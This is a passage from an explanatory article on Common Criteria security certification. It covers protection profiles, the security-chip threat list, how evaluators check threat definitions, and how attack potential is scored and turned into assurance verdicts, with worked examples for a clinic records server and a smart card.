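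Atsec raised several objections in blog posts while the reform was under discussion. Its *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012) supports making evaluations as objective and repeatable as possible but mocks how often the reformers used those words. It reads the vision statement as an admission that members had failed to set a common, sufficiently high standard, and infers that some nations no longer trusted others' certificates at the levels they used to accept. If so, the lower limit was partly a response to uneven quality among laboratories and certification bodies, which a better list of threats would not fix.

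Another objection concerned cost. Vendors can spread the cost of a certificate over all the countries that recognize it, but atsec (2012) argued that a customer who needs an evaluation outside the arrangement has to bear the whole cost, even for an off-the-shelf product. A government that wanted deep analysis of a product with no collaborative profile would therefore pay more than before. In a separate post, atsec (2012) feared that work on profiles would draw effort away from modernizing the standard itself, whose latest release contained only minor changes. As a laboratory, atsec earns its living from evaluations and has an interest in deep ones. Still, its *One year after the Vision Statement* (2013) rejected neither collaborative profiles nor a new arrangement.

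The broadest complaint was that evaluation under profiles gives less assurance. Corsec's *NIAP's Targeted Assurance Protection Profiles* replies that such profiles are different, not less secure. This reply has some merit, since tests written for one type of product can be more specific than the general work an EAL requires. For example, a profile can specify exactly which encryption settings the laboratory should try.

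But exact conformance also fixes the assurance work. If the profile does not call for source code analysis, a vendor willing to hand over its code cannot have that analysis covered by the same certificate. A laboratory with a fixed list of checks also has less room to pursue a weakness that nobody foresaw when the profile was written. *CC 2022 Transition* (2024), by the laboratory atsec, calls exact conformance the "specification-based" approach and contrasts it with an "attack-based" approach, which uses strict or demonstrable conformance and the EALs.

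### Seven threats for security chips

The profile for security chips combines a shared threat list with deep analysis. These chips protect payment cards, electronic passports and login tokens, and their makers have had a common profile for nearly two decades. Atmel, Infineon, NXP, Renesas and STMicroelectronics' *Security IC Platform Protection Profile* (2007) was the first in the current line. Inside Secure, Infineon, NXP and STMicroelectronics' *Security IC Platform Protection Profile with Augmentation Packages* (2014) followed, and the current edition is Infineon, NXP, STMicroelectronics and Thales' *Security IC Platform Protection Profile including Functional Packages* (2025). Eurosmart, the European industry association that maintains the profile, announced in *BSI-CC-PP-0084-V2-2026 and BSI-CC-PP-0125-2026* (2026) that BSI had certified this edition under the number BSI-CC-PP-0084-V2-2026.

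The core profile contains seven threats.

| Threat | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T.Leak-Inherent | Measures signals that the chip gives off in normal use | Working out a key from variations in power consumption |
| T.Phys-Probing | Measures directly inside the chip | Placing needle probes on the circuit |
| T.Malfunction | Pushes the chip outside its normal operating conditions | Causing an error with a brief disturbance in the power supply |
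| T.Phys-Manipulation | Alters the circuit or the stored data | Cutting a connection with a laser or ion beam |
| T.Leak-Forced | Causes a fault or alters the chip so that it leaks secrets | Comparing correct and faulty results to find a key |
| T.Abuse-Func | Uses functions that should be unavailable after delivery | Reading data through factory test commands |
| T.RND | Predicts the chip's random numbers | Exploiting statistical patterns in them to guess a key |

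There is also one policy, that every chip must carry a unique identification, and two assumptions. The first is that the companies handling the chip between its delivery and the end customer keep it secure. The second is that the software installed on the chip treats keys and other sensitive data properly. The chip cannot protect this data if that software is malicious, so the finished card's evaluators must examine the software. They receive a summary of the chip evaluation, which may recommend further tests of the hardware and software together.

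The profile requires strict conformance and at least EAL4, with several additions. One addition raises the vulnerability analysis to the level of EAL6 and EAL7, so the chip must resist attackers with high attack potential. Chip makers can therefore share the same security problem and still have their chips tested in depth, because the laboratory searches for attacks.

The 2025 edition summarizes in detail the changes made since 2014, and none of them alters the seven core threats. The main reason is probably that each threat describes a way of interacting with the chip without specifying the technique, so a new method of measuring power consumption still falls under T.Leak-Inherent. The chip makers give examples of techniques in an annex but warn that these are not comprehensive guidance for an evaluation.

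Specialists maintain the knowledge that is more likely to change in separate documents. The profile refers evaluators to another document for the definition of high attack potential. CCDB's *Technical Communities Policy Guidance* (2024) points to a set of supporting documents for smart cards and similar devices, and sets rules for communities that contribute such documents without writing a collaborative profile. Experts can therefore update the attack guidance without changing the certified threat list.

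Authors can also extend the list with separate packages. The 2025 edition has five optional packages, one of which adds the threat that someone passes off a counterfeit device as the real chip. Eurosmart's *Security IC Platform Augmentation Package* supplemented the 2014 edition with entries for chips that store data in external memory. Strict conformance makes this easy because a vendor may always add threats.

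International recognition is more limited. The chip profile is not a collaborative one, so CCRA members don't have to recognize certificates based on it above EAL2. In a separate agreement, European governments defined a technical domain for smart cards and similar devices. BSI's *European recognition of Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC)/Common Criteria (CC) certificates* records that the agreement at first recognized only the certification bodies of Germany, France, Great Britain and the Netherlands for this domain.

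### What a shared list costs

Shared profiles change slowly. The chip profile went almost twelve years between its last two editions. Version 2.2e of the network device profile dated from March 2020, and the Portal announced its replacement in December 2023. The delay matters less for chips, because the threats in that profile are general and vendors may add to them. Under exact conformance, a vendor that learns of a new threat cannot add it to the Security Target until the profile changes, so exact conformance suits a slowly revised profile only if the threats hardly change.

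Vendors also influence the drafting. All four sponsors of the chip profile make products that laboratories will evaluate against it. Eurosmart's *Public Consultation on Draft PP-0084* (2025) gave outsiders twelve days to comment, though most of the revision only aligned the text with CC:2022. The sponsors did not use their position to choose a weak attacker, but this doesn't prove they were neutral, since a demanding profile may also help established makers by keeping newcomers out. Government control does not guarantee openness either. Most of NIAP's technical communities admitted members by invitation only when Corsec described them.

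A convenient assumption does more harm in a profile than in one vendor's Security Target, because every conforming product inherits it. Most profiles assume that administrators or users are trustworthy, as atsec observes, and the network device profile in the previous section is an example. Under exact conformance, a vendor whose product could withstand a malicious administrator cannot claim this unless the profile includes an option for it.

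Some products fit no profile. Saab's information gateway, the example in the first section, could still get a certificate without one. In the United States, however, NIAP requires an approved profile, so a new kind of product cannot be certified until somebody writes one for it. That takes enough vendors, buyers and laboratories who already understand the product and its attackers, and a new technology may have very few of them.

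## Checking the written threats: completeness or consistency

A developer whose product fits no Protection Profile (PP) writes the threat list alone, and the evaluator may be the first outsider to read it. Under the Common Criteria (CC), evaluators confirm that each entry has the required parts, that the rest of the document addresses every entry, and that the requirements don't contradict one another. They do not judge whether the list is complete. Some certification bodies have wider powers under their own rules or national law.

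"Complete" can mean three things here. A threat is complete in form when it names an agent, an asset and an adverse action. A set of objectives is complete in coverage when it addresses every threat, policy and assumption in the document. A threat list is complete in substance when it includes every threat that matters for the product. Evaluators have steps for checking form and coverage, but none for checking substance.

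The standard uses "complete" to describe coverage of the entries a document lists. In version 3.1 of Part 1, Common Criteria (2017) calls a tracing "complete with respect to the security problem definition" if every entry in that definition has at least one objective. A document with one threat and one objective for it would meet this criterion.

### The security problem as an axiom

Evaluators have no step for checking the substance of the security problem definition (SPD) because the standard treats it as "axiomatic". An evaluation takes the SPD as given, much as a proof takes its axioms as given. The evaluator's task is the same whether the SPD's author spent months on a risk assessment or guessed.

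Version 3.1 of Common Criteria follows this rule with a warning that the usefulness of an evaluation's results depends strongly on the Security Target (ST), and that the usefulness of the ST depends strongly on the quality of the SPD. According to the standard, it is therefore often worthwhile to spend significant resources on the SPD and to use well-defined processes. This is only advice, since it appears in an annex labeled informative. The 2022 edition of Part 1 keeps the SPD axiomatic, moves the warning into a note, and refers authors to ISO/IEC's guide for help with the derivation.

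Part 1 doesn't give a reason for this rule, but a passage in the Common Evaluation Methodology (CEM) suggests one. Authors may invent new assurance requirements, and version 3.1 of the CEM (Common Criteria, 2017) has the evaluator confirm that these are measurable and avoid subjective judgment. A requirement that a list contain every relevant threat would probably fail that test. Two competent laboratories could disagree about which threats are relevant, and neither could show that it had thought of them all. Countries that recognize each other's certificates need laboratories to reach the same verdicts, so they have a reason to keep such questions out of evaluations.

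### The steps for the security problem

Part 3 of the standard sets four requirements for an SPD, and the CEM has a step, called a work unit, for each. The work units for a Security Target are in the ASE_SPD family, and those for a profile are in APE_SPD, with nearly the same wording. Their stated aim is to determine that the security problem is "clearly defined". The failing entries in the table are invented.

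| Work unit | What the evaluator must confirm | An entry that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| ASE_SPD.1-1 | The SPD describes the threats that the product or its surroundings must counter | No threats at all, although an objective claims to counter one |
| ASE_SPD.1-2 | Every threat has an agent, an asset and an adverse action | "Hackers may exploit weak encryption" (no asset) |
| ASE_SPD.1-3 | Every policy is a rule or guideline, clear enough to trace objectives to it | "The clinic takes security seriously" |
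| ASE_SPD.1-4 | Every assumption is detailed enough for customers to compare it with their own site | "The surroundings are secure" |

If all the objectives derive from policies and assumptions, the steps on threats do not apply, and the evaluator treats them as satisfied.

The CEM lists only the document under evaluation as evidence for these four steps. The evaluator does not need to see the developer's risk assessment, the threat tree or the record of threats the author considered and removed. Without these, an evaluator who wanted to judge the substance of the threat list would have to start from scratch.

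The four steps are almost unchanged in the 2022 edition of the CEM. They also stay the same as the assurance level rises, because the family has only one component, so an evaluator at EAL7 checks the SPD exactly as an evaluator at EAL2 does. According to a note in the 2022 edition of Part 1, assurance requirements play no role in covering the security problem. A sponsor who pays for a higher level gets more scrutiny of the product but no additional check for missing threats.

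The standard is less clear about unrealistic assumptions. According to another note in the 2022 edition of Common Criteria Part 1, evaluation helps to detect assumptions that are unrealistic for the type of product, and these "can become unacceptable". But the work unit on assumptions only concerns whether customers can understand them, so it wouldn't exclude an unrealistic but clear assumption such as "No member of staff ever makes a mistake". An evaluator who wanted to reject that assumption would have to rely on the note, or on the check for misleading product descriptions discussed below.

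### The steps for objectives and requirements

Evaluators have more to judge when they reach the security objectives, because they must now determine whether the objectives "adequately and completely" address the SPD. If any threat, policy or assumption has no objective that traces back to it, Common Criteria requires a fail verdict.

The evaluator also judges the explanation that accompanies the tracing table. It must show that if the product and its surroundings achieve all the objectives linked to a threat, the threat is removed or reduced to an acceptable level. It must also show that each objective contributes to this result. Where an objective closely matches its threat, the justification can be as short as "Security Objective X directly counters Threat Y".

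Evaluators also trace in the other direction, from objectives back to entries in the SPD, and this is the closest the CEM comes to a test for missing threats. If an objective traces back to no entry, Common Criteria gives three possible explanations: the rationale is incomplete, the objective has no useful purpose, or the SPD is incomplete. An evaluator may discover that the developer built a defense but forgot to name the attack it was for. But this check can only reveal threats the developer has already addressed, and the developer can also fix the mismatch by deleting the objective.

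The functional requirements go through similar checks. Each must trace to an objective for the product, and together they must be sufficient to achieve every such objective. A profile often leaves blanks for vendors to fill in, so its evaluator has the harder task of determining that the objectives would be met for "every conceivable completion" of the blanks.

The evaluator also looks for contradictions. One of Common Criteria's examples is a document that requires the product to log who did what and lets certain users read the logs, but also requires that those users cannot observe those actions. Another is a document that requires the product to erase old data and also to restore the system to an earlier state that depends on that data.

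Evaluators check the choice of assurance requirements less strictly. The author must explain the choice, but any coherent explanation is acceptable if it is not obviously inconsistent with the rest of the document. The developer can resolve the mismatch described earlier, between a very capable attacker and a weak vulnerability analysis, by paying for a deeper analysis or by rewriting the threat to describe a less capable attacker. Either change makes the document consistent, but only the deeper analysis gives a buyer information about how well the product resists strong attackers.

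### Comparison with a profile

If the ST claims a profile, the evaluator compares the ST's threats with an outside list, the one in the profile. Under strict or exact conformance, the ST fails if it omits a threat on that list. Under exact conformance, it also fails if it adds one.

This moves the question of substance to the profile, whose own evaluation uses the same four steps. Later evaluators have little reason to return to it, because when an ST builds on a certified profile, the CEM allows them to skip analyses already done for the profile and assume they were correct. They record what they skipped in the technical report. If the profile misses a threat, evaluators of many products may apply the rules correctly and never consider it.

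### Targets at the lowest level

Under version 3.1, a developer can leave out the SPD, but only at EAL1. Writing a Security Target may be a major part of the total effort in a low-assurance evaluation, so Common Criteria permits a shorter form, the low assurance ST. It describes the product and states the functional and assurance requirements and the objectives for the product's surroundings. It can omit threats, policies and assumptions, as well as objectives for the product itself. A buyer can learn from it what functions the product has, but not what problem they are supposed to solve.

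CC:2022 is a little stricter than version 3.1, under which the evaluator of a short target only had to check that it identified the objectives for the operational environment. Under the 2022 edition of the CEM, the evaluator must trace each of those objectives to a threat, a policy or an assumption. A target with any such objective therefore needs at least one entry in an SPD. That entry can be an assumption, so an EAL1 target may still contain no threats.

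### A target with an obvious gap

The clinic records server from the earlier section shows how a missing threat can go unnoticed in these steps. Its four entries were an outsider reading records in transit, an outsider guessing a password, a policy that staff must authenticate, and an assumption that the server is in a locked room. Suppose the developer submits these four as the whole SPD, at EAL2 and without a profile.

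The written threats don't include a member of staff who logs in properly and reads the records of a neighbor, colleague or celebrity they are not treating. Anyone who has worked in a clinic would probably think of this threat. The server has no defense against it, because every authenticated user can open every record.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Threats have an agent, an asset and an adverse action | Pass |
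| The policy and the assumption are clear | Pass |
| Every entry has sufficient objectives | Pass |
| Every objective for the product has suitable requirements | Pass |
| Requirements include the others they depend on | Pass, once the author adds user identification, which authentication depends on |
| Requirements do not contradict one another | Pass |
| Threats match those of a claimed profile | Not applicable |
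| The product type does not mislead buyers | Probably a pass, if the introduction mentions the missing control |

The last row refers to the evaluator's review of the ST's introduction. Buyers expect certain functions from certain types of product, and Common Criteria lists cases where the type would mislead them, such as a cash-machine card that cannot identify or authenticate anyone, or a firewall that is secure only if everyone who can connect through it is benign. The evaluator of the clinic server might well decide that buyers expect a records system to control which staff can open which files. If the server lacks that function, the CEM requires the evaluator to determine that the introduction "adequately discusses this absence". The developer can add a sentence saying that the server does not control which staff can open which files. The buyer is then better informed, but the threat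 is still missing from the SPD and the server is unchanged.

Testing might not expose the problem either. A tester could log in as a nurse and open every record in the clinic without breaking any requirement in the ST. The CC defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can use to violate the functional requirements, so this weakness would not count as one.

Suppose a more candid developer sells an identical server and includes the threat from staff. If no objective addresses that threat, the evaluator must fail the target. The developer could build access controls, but it would be cheaper to add an objective for the server's surroundings, such as that the clinic will train its staff and discipline anyone who misuses records. The evaluator might accept this, because the standard counts deterrence as a way to diminish a threat. The clinic would at least see that it was responsible for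 training and disciplining its staff.

A developer who names a threat has more to justify, risks a fail verdict, and produces a document that makes the product look more demanding to use. In these steps, a developer who omits the threat avoids all three.

Critics noticed early how much evaluation depended on documents. In Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007), Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, said, "You are testing the paperwork." This is accurate for the SPD, where the document is the only evidence, but too strong for a whole evaluation, since evaluators test the product even at EAL1. In the same article, the computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro objected that even the higher levels required only a rigorous correspondence between the code and its specification, not a review of the code for bugs. Checking the code against its specification also cannot reveal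 a threat that the specification omits.

### What certification bodies can refuse

The main reason to think anyone judges completeness in practice is that certification bodies review the laboratory's work, and some have published expectations that go beyond the CEM.

The most explicit wording comes from the Swedish certification body, CSEC, whose *Scheme note 18* (2024) requires the security problem in an ST to be "well-defined, non-trivial" and not misleading, given the type and description of the product. CSEC presents the note as a clarification of the standard, but none of the four work units contains a test for triviality. A certifier could use this wording against the clinic server, arguing that listing only outside attackers for a records system gives a misleading picture of the problem. The developer could reply that the note does not define "non-trivial" or list the threats that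 a given type of product must address.

CSEC also requires the SPD to show how each attacker can interact with the product and which assets each threat exposes. This requirement is nominally about form, but it makes gaps easier to find. If the clinic's author has to write that outsiders can reach the server only through the network, a certifier can compare that with the rest of the description and ask about people who use a workstation with a valid password.

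Under CSEC's *Scheme Note 27* (2018), a certifier briefly reads the ST when the sponsor applies, before certification begins. If the certifier cannot tell whether certification is possible or what it would cost, CSEC puts the application on hold until the developer corrects the ST. The note's examples of reasons for a hold are that the ST contradicts itself, conflicts with the CC or its supporting documents, leaves the product's scope unclear or uses ambiguous terms. A missing threat is not among these examples, although the list is not exhaustive. CSEC wrote the note because some applicants had submitted STs too poor to judge quickly, which suggests that certifiers spend much of this early review on basic quality.

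French law goes further. Under Decree 2002-535, if the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, finds when the sponsor submits the evaluation file that the security objectives are not relevant given applicable standards, technical rules or good practice, it tells the sponsor that it cannot certify the product on the basis of that file. The decree is reproduced in course material from UNJF, a French provider of online law teaching, and is still cited in the *Manuel qualité* (2025), the quality manual of ANSSI's certification center.

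Here ANSSI is judging substance, because it compares the document with something outside it. If good practice for medical records includes limiting staff access, ANSSI could refuse the clinic server for having no objective to limit it. This power applies to objectives, not threats, but a developer would normally have to add the threat to justify the new objective. The power is weaker for a new kind of product, because there may be no standards or settled practice for ANSSI to cite.

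It is hard to tell how often certification bodies object to a missing threat. CSEC uses the outcome of its application review internally and sends the sponsor or evaluator only a brief statement if the ST falls short. Outsiders cannot see how many applications it has held up, or whether any were held up over the choice of threats. The published rules allow the Swedish and French bodies to raise the issue, but do not show that they regularly do.

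The US scheme's rule on core functions, described in the previous section, concerns the scope of the product. atsec's *Understanding the Update to NIAP Policy Letter #12* reports that since February 2025 NIAP has defined core functionality as the primary purpose the vendor markets the product for. The rule makes it harder to hide a function from evaluation, but the profile's authors still choose which threats to that function to include.

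In a draft of Part 1 of the standard's newest edition, the fifth, ISO/IEC advises evaluation authorities to check products, properties and methods carefully to determine that an evaluation provides meaningful results. This may encourage certification bodies to take a broader view, which could include asking whether the threats make sense, but the advice comes with no procedure or verdict.

### Reviewers, attackers and buyers

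Profiles get a wider audience than a single vendor's ST. In the revision history of the network device profile, Common Criteria (2020) records that the authors incorporated comments from a review by the Common Criteria Development Board in January 2015 and published an updated draft for public review in July 2016. Vendors, laboratories and governments could therefore have pointed out missing threats, and competitors are likely to notice different gaps. The history is good evidence that there was an opportunity for debate, but it is weak evidence that anyone used it to improve the threat list, because it does not describe what the reviewers objected to.

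Evaluators can also find gaps through vulnerability analysis, in which they search for ways to attack the product. Suppose the clinic server has a maintenance port that lets anyone who reaches it over the network read records without logging in. None of the listed threats mentions the port, but using it violates the requirement to authenticate users first, so the evaluator can report it. The staff member in the example, however, logs in properly and violates no requirement. Vulnerability analysis can find an unforeseen *method* of causing a harm that the requirements already forbid, but it is much less likely to find a harm that the author never considered.

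Assumptions narrow the search further. The EU scheme's regulation (EUR-Lex version, 2025) defines the level of vulnerability analysis by the product's resistance to exploitation "in its operational environment". If the maintenance port were on the back of the server, an attacker would first have to enter a room that is locked under the ST's assumptions. The evaluator could then set the attack aside, even if many clinics leave that room unlocked.

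NIAP adds a check that starts from known flaws. According to atsec, a May 2025 policy prescribes search terms for finding vulnerabilities and keeps a product off the US list mainly if it has "crucial security-relevant vulnerabilities". This search can catch a serious published flaw in a component, but it is unlikely to reveal that a records server gives staff too much access.

Under Part 1 of Common Criteria version 3.1, when errors or vulnerabilities surface in a certified product already in use, the developer may repair the product or change the ST to exclude the vulnerabilities from the scope of the evaluation. An attack that exposes a gap in the threat list can therefore lead the developer to narrow the claim rather than add the missing threat. With either change, the old results may no longer be valid, and regaining confidence may take a re-evaluation.

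That leaves the buyer to look for missing threats. Common Criteria advises the owner of the assets to check carefully whether the security problem definition (SPD) matches their own security problem, and whether the actual operating environment can meet the objectives set for it. If either check fails, the product may be unsuitable despite its certificate. The clinic's manager would have to read four correct entries and notice that a fifth is missing. In its list of questions that a security target (ST) can help answer, Common Criteria marks "Does the TOE [the product under evaluation] address my security problem" as one for an expert.

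## Testing the product against an attacker of stated strength

After a Security Target (ST) passes, the laboratory tests the product. Evaluators first run functional tests to see whether the security functions work as specified. They then do a vulnerability analysis, in which they act as an attacker whose strength depends on the assurance level. The product passes if an attacker of that strength cannot break it, even if a stronger one could.

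### Functional tests

From EAL2 upward, evaluators compare the developer's expected and actual test results, then repeat some of the tests and add their own. At the highest grade of test coverage, they must determine that the developer has completely tested every interface to the security functions, according to *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) from the CCMB, the standard's maintenance board.

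In a functional test of the clinic records server from the earlier sections, a tester might enter five wrong passwords and check that the account locks. This shows that the lock works, but not whether an intruder could bypass the login page, which is covered by the vulnerability analysis.

### The five grades of vulnerability analysis

The CC groups its requirements for this analysis into a family called AVA_VAN, which has five grades. Each assurance level includes one grade, and a sponsor may add a higher one, as makers of security chips do.

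| Grade | Attacker | What evaluators search | Assurance levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | Basic | Public sources | EAL1 |
| AVA_VAN.2 | Basic | Also the ST, guidance, interface specification, design and security architecture | EAL2, EAL3 |
| AVA_VAN.3 | Enhanced-Basic | Also a selected part of the source code or its equivalent | EAL4 |
| AVA_VAN.4 | Moderate | All of the above, with the full source code or equivalent, by a method fixed in advance | EAL5 |
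| AVA_VAN.5 | High | As for AVA_VAN.4 | EAL6, EAL7 |

The official description of EAL1 doesn't specify an attacker, but evaluators following the evaluation methodology (CEM) assume one with Basic attack potential. AVA_VAN.1, the vulnerability assessment component used at EAL1, therefore differs from AVA_VAN.2 only in how thoroughly evaluators search for vulnerabilities.

At AVA_VAN.3, evaluators follow up on what Common Criteria calls "areas of concern". These are parts of the evidence that meet their requirements but look prone to error, such as an unusually complex interface. At AVA_VAN.4, evaluators must state beforehand what they will examine and how.

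The top grade, AVA_VAN.5, was poorly defined for years. *Scheme Note 11* (2013), from the Swedish certification body CSEC, pointed out that the standard described AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5 identically except for the attacker's strength. It also noted that the CEM had no method for AVA_VAN.5, so CSEC had to provide its own guidelines. The 2022 CEM has a method copied from AVA_VAN.4, but CCMB later had to restore a step lost in the copying.

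### From a list of weaknesses to a verdict

Evaluators first check that the product is configured as the ST describes and that the test site meets the relevant objectives for the surroundings. For example, if the ST allows only one network connection, the test site must have only one.

The evaluators then search public sources for weaknesses. At the lower grades, they search mailing lists, security forums, magazines and research papers about the product itself. From AVA_VAN.3, Common Criteria adds conference papers and university research, and widens the search to the technologies the developer built the product from. For software, ISO/IEC (2012) gives more specific guidance based on two public catalogues, one of common weaknesses and one of common attack patterns.

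From AVA_VAN.2, evaluators also study the developer's documents and form hypotheses about what might go wrong. They consider five general kinds of attack:

- bypassing a security function;
- tampering with it;
- attacking it directly, for example by guessing passwords;
- monitoring signals that reveal secrets;
- exploiting misuse, such as a setting that the guidance explains badly.

Evaluators check that the product implements a cryptographic algorithm correctly, but under the CEM they don't consider attacks that exploit a flaw in the algorithm itself.

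The result is a list of *potential* vulnerabilities. Evaluators rank them by how likely each is to exist, how strong an attacker would have to be to exploit it, and how much control the attacker would gain. They may remove any that can't be exploited in the product's stated surroundings, such as one that requires opening the case of a server in a locked room, but they must record why.

The evaluators try to carry out the remaining attacks. They write a test for each one in enough detail for another evaluator to repeat it, and they may improvise further tests. They don't have to test attacks that clearly need a stronger attacker than the grade specifies, and they can stop partway through an attack if the rest would clearly work. When an attack succeeds, they calculate how much effort it took.

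### The points table

The CEM measures that effort as attack potential. Evaluators score an attack on five factors and add up the points.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day; 1 for up to a week; 2 for up to two weeks; 4 for up to a month; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for up to two, three, four, five and six months; 19 for anything longer |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
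| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited access 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none: attack not possible |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialized 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke types 9 |

Elapsed time is the time an attacker takes to find the weakness, develop the attack and carry it out. A proficient person knows how products of this type behave, while an expert also knows the underlying algorithms and attack techniques. Restricted knowledge is information that the developer shares under a non-disclosure agreement. Sensitive knowledge stays within particular teams, and critical knowledge with only a few individuals.

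The window of opportunity is how much access the attack requires. Access is rated easy if the attacker needs less than a day and fewer than ten samples of the product, and difficult if it takes at least a month or a hundred samples. If a score falls near a boundary, evaluators may choose a value between the two in the table.

The total determines the verdict.

| Points for a successful attack | Attacker it takes | Highest grade the product still meets | Highest assurance level |
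|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.2 | EAL3 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.3 | EAL4 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.4 | EAL5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | AVA_VAN.5 | EAL7 |

### A worked calculation

Suppose evaluators find a way for an outsider to read records on the clinic server without logging in. An expert with ordinary equipment needed ten days to work out the attack, and relied on an interface document that the developer shares only under a non-disclosure agreement. Carrying it out takes a few hours on the clinic's network.

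| Factor | Level | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to two weeks | 2 |
| Expertise | Expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Restricted | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy | 1 |
| Equipment | Standard | 0 |
| **Total** | | **12** |

An attack with 12 points takes an Enhanced-Basic attacker. The server passes an evaluation at EAL2, because it only has to resist a Basic attacker. It fails at EAL4, and the developer must fix the weakness to get the certificate.

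The same flaw in the server can lead to a different result depending on how restricted the information needed for the attack is. If the interface document were on the developer's public website, knowledge of the product would score 0 instead of 3, the total would fall to 9, and the server would fail at every level. If the attack required design details that only one team inside the company has, knowledge would score 7 and the total would be 16, enough to pass at EAL4.

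### Separate rules for smart cards

Evaluators of smart cards and similar chips use a different table. Merle, the technical manager of a French laboratory, explains in the presentation *Rating Attack Potential for Smartcards* that researchers study attacks on these cards intensively, that the state of the art changes very quickly, and that powerful attacks are not necessarily costly. An industry group of chip and card makers, laboratories and certification bodies drew up the rules. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024) is a recent version, and ENISA's 2025 document of the same title adapts the rules for the EU scheme.

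The main difference is that evaluators score an attack twice and add the two scores to get its rating. The identification score covers the effort of finding the attack and showing that it is possible, which produces a script. The exploitation score covers the effort of following that script to carry out the full attack.

Thiebeauld (2015) gives the example of extracting an encryption key from a chip by statistical analysis.

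| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under a month: 3 | Under a day: 3 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | Critical: 6 | Public: 0 |
| Samples | Fewer than ten: 0 | Fewer than ten: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialized: 3 | Specialized: 4 |
| **Sum** | **17** | **9** |

The total is 26 points. According to the industry association GlobalPlatform (2026), a card that can be broken by an attack scoring 25 to 30 points resists only Moderate attackers, and resistance to High attackers requires a score of at least 31. The chip profile described earlier requires resistance to High attackers, so this chip would fail.

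It might well have passed under the general table. If finding the attack took three weeks, that table would give 4 points for time, 6 for expertise, 11 for knowledge and 4 for equipment. The total is 25, which is beyond High even before adding points for access. The smart-card rules are stricter, at least in this example.

Adding the two scores together loses information. A criminal who obtains the script faces only the 9 points of exploitation. Another attack with the same total might be just as hard to repeat as to find, which would make it much less dangerous to a bank with millions of identical cards.

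Laboratories can tune their equipment and save time by using open samples, which are chips loaded with test software or known secrets. Most attackers don't have these. According to Merle, the rules account for this by having evaluators rate the attack as they performed it, with extra points for the open samples. Evaluators then estimate the total for an attack without open samples and use the lower of the two totals.

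Hardware devices with security boxes are another exception, besides smart cards. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023) has its own table for them, in which access to samples and window of opportunity are separate factors.

### Known weaknesses in certified products

A residual vulnerability is a known weakness that the stated attacker cannot exploit in the stated surroundings. The clinic server's 12-point weakness is a residual vulnerability at EAL2. It does not affect the verdict, so the developer can leave it in the product and still get the certificate.

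To pass, a product only has to resist attackers up to the strength stated in its claim. Certifying a server against Basic attackers therefore doesn't show that it can resist stronger ones. Very few products would pass if they had to withstand attackers of unlimited skill and patience.

Evaluators must report each residual vulnerability to the certification body, including where they learned of it, which requirement it would breach and how many points it scored for difficulty of exploitation. These details go into the technical report, which is normally confidential, so the laboratory, the developer and the certification body may know of a weakness that the buyer doesn't.

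The list of reported weaknesses may also be short because the evaluators did not look further. According to CSEC's *Scheme Note 22* (2022), evaluators tend to disregard attacks that need an attacker two or more steps above the one in the claim. At EAL2, they would probably report a weakness that takes an Enhanced-Basic attacker but might ignore one that takes a High attacker. An empty list at EAL2 is therefore poor evidence that a product can withstand a well-equipped group. The attacker strength needed to exploit a weakness can also fall after certification, as tools spread and techniques become public.

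### How far evaluators agree

Evaluators can disagree about how many points an attack should get, and they may not find the same attacks. They notice some weaknesses by chance while doing other work. Common Criteria allows this, even though it depends on the evaluator's experience and is, in the standard's words, "not reproducible in approach". The evaluator must document the findings so that others can check the conclusions.

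The points leave room for disagreement because the bands are narrow. The Enhanced-Basic band covers only four values, while the steps within a factor are worth up to six. If one evaluator rates access as moderate and another rates it as difficult, their totals differ by six points and always fall in different bands, unless both are beyond High.

Even the worked example in the CEM is hard to reproduce. A four-digit code with no repeated digits has 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possibilities, or 5,026 after removing 14 simple sequences. An attacker who can make 60 guesses an hour needs 2,513 guesses on average, or about 42 hours. The example gives this attack a total of 1, which is too low to rate. But in the CEM's table, 42 hours scores 1 and the "easy access" in the example scores another 1, and a total of 2 counts as Basic. The product fails either way, but at EAL2 a one-point difference between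 9 and 10 would change the verdict.

Research on a related scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), suggests that such differences are common. CVSS is widely used to rate the severity of software flaws.

In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), 196 professional users of CVSS, a scale for the severity of security flaws, rated common types of flaw inconsistently on several of the scale's components. In a follow-up with 59 of them, 68% gave a different severity rating to a flaw they had rated before. The inconsistency was related more to the scale's components than to the users' experience, so hiring more experienced raters might not remove it.

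The study did not involve Common Criteria evaluators, who spend far longer on a product than survey participants do and whose reasoning a certifier reviews. But people using either scale have to sort attacks into categories with vague boundaries, so Common Criteria ratings are probably somewhat inconsistent too.

According to Merle, the smart-card industry group rated many standard attacks together to give laboratories reference points for their own ratings. This should help most with familiar attacks, since a new one has no agreed rating to copy. The version history in CCDB (2013) records that the editors also clarified the rules in December 2007, stating explicitly that evaluators must add the points for identification and exploitation. This suggests that some readers had been unsure whether to do so.

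### Objections to adding up the factors

The point values have no firm basis. Common Criteria says they are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for particular technologies, and certification bodies can require a different method. It also says that no such table can cover every circumstance, but that this one should give a better indication than having none. Evaluators may depart from the total if they justify doing so, for example when an attack depends on an unlikely coincidence. The table also helps certifiers, who can challenge a score for expertise or time more easily than a general opinion that an attack is difficult.

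Adding the factors also treats them as independent, although an attacker can often trade one for another, such as by buying better equipment to save time. To account for this, the CEM says evaluators should rate the lowest-scoring combination, which works only if they think of that combination.

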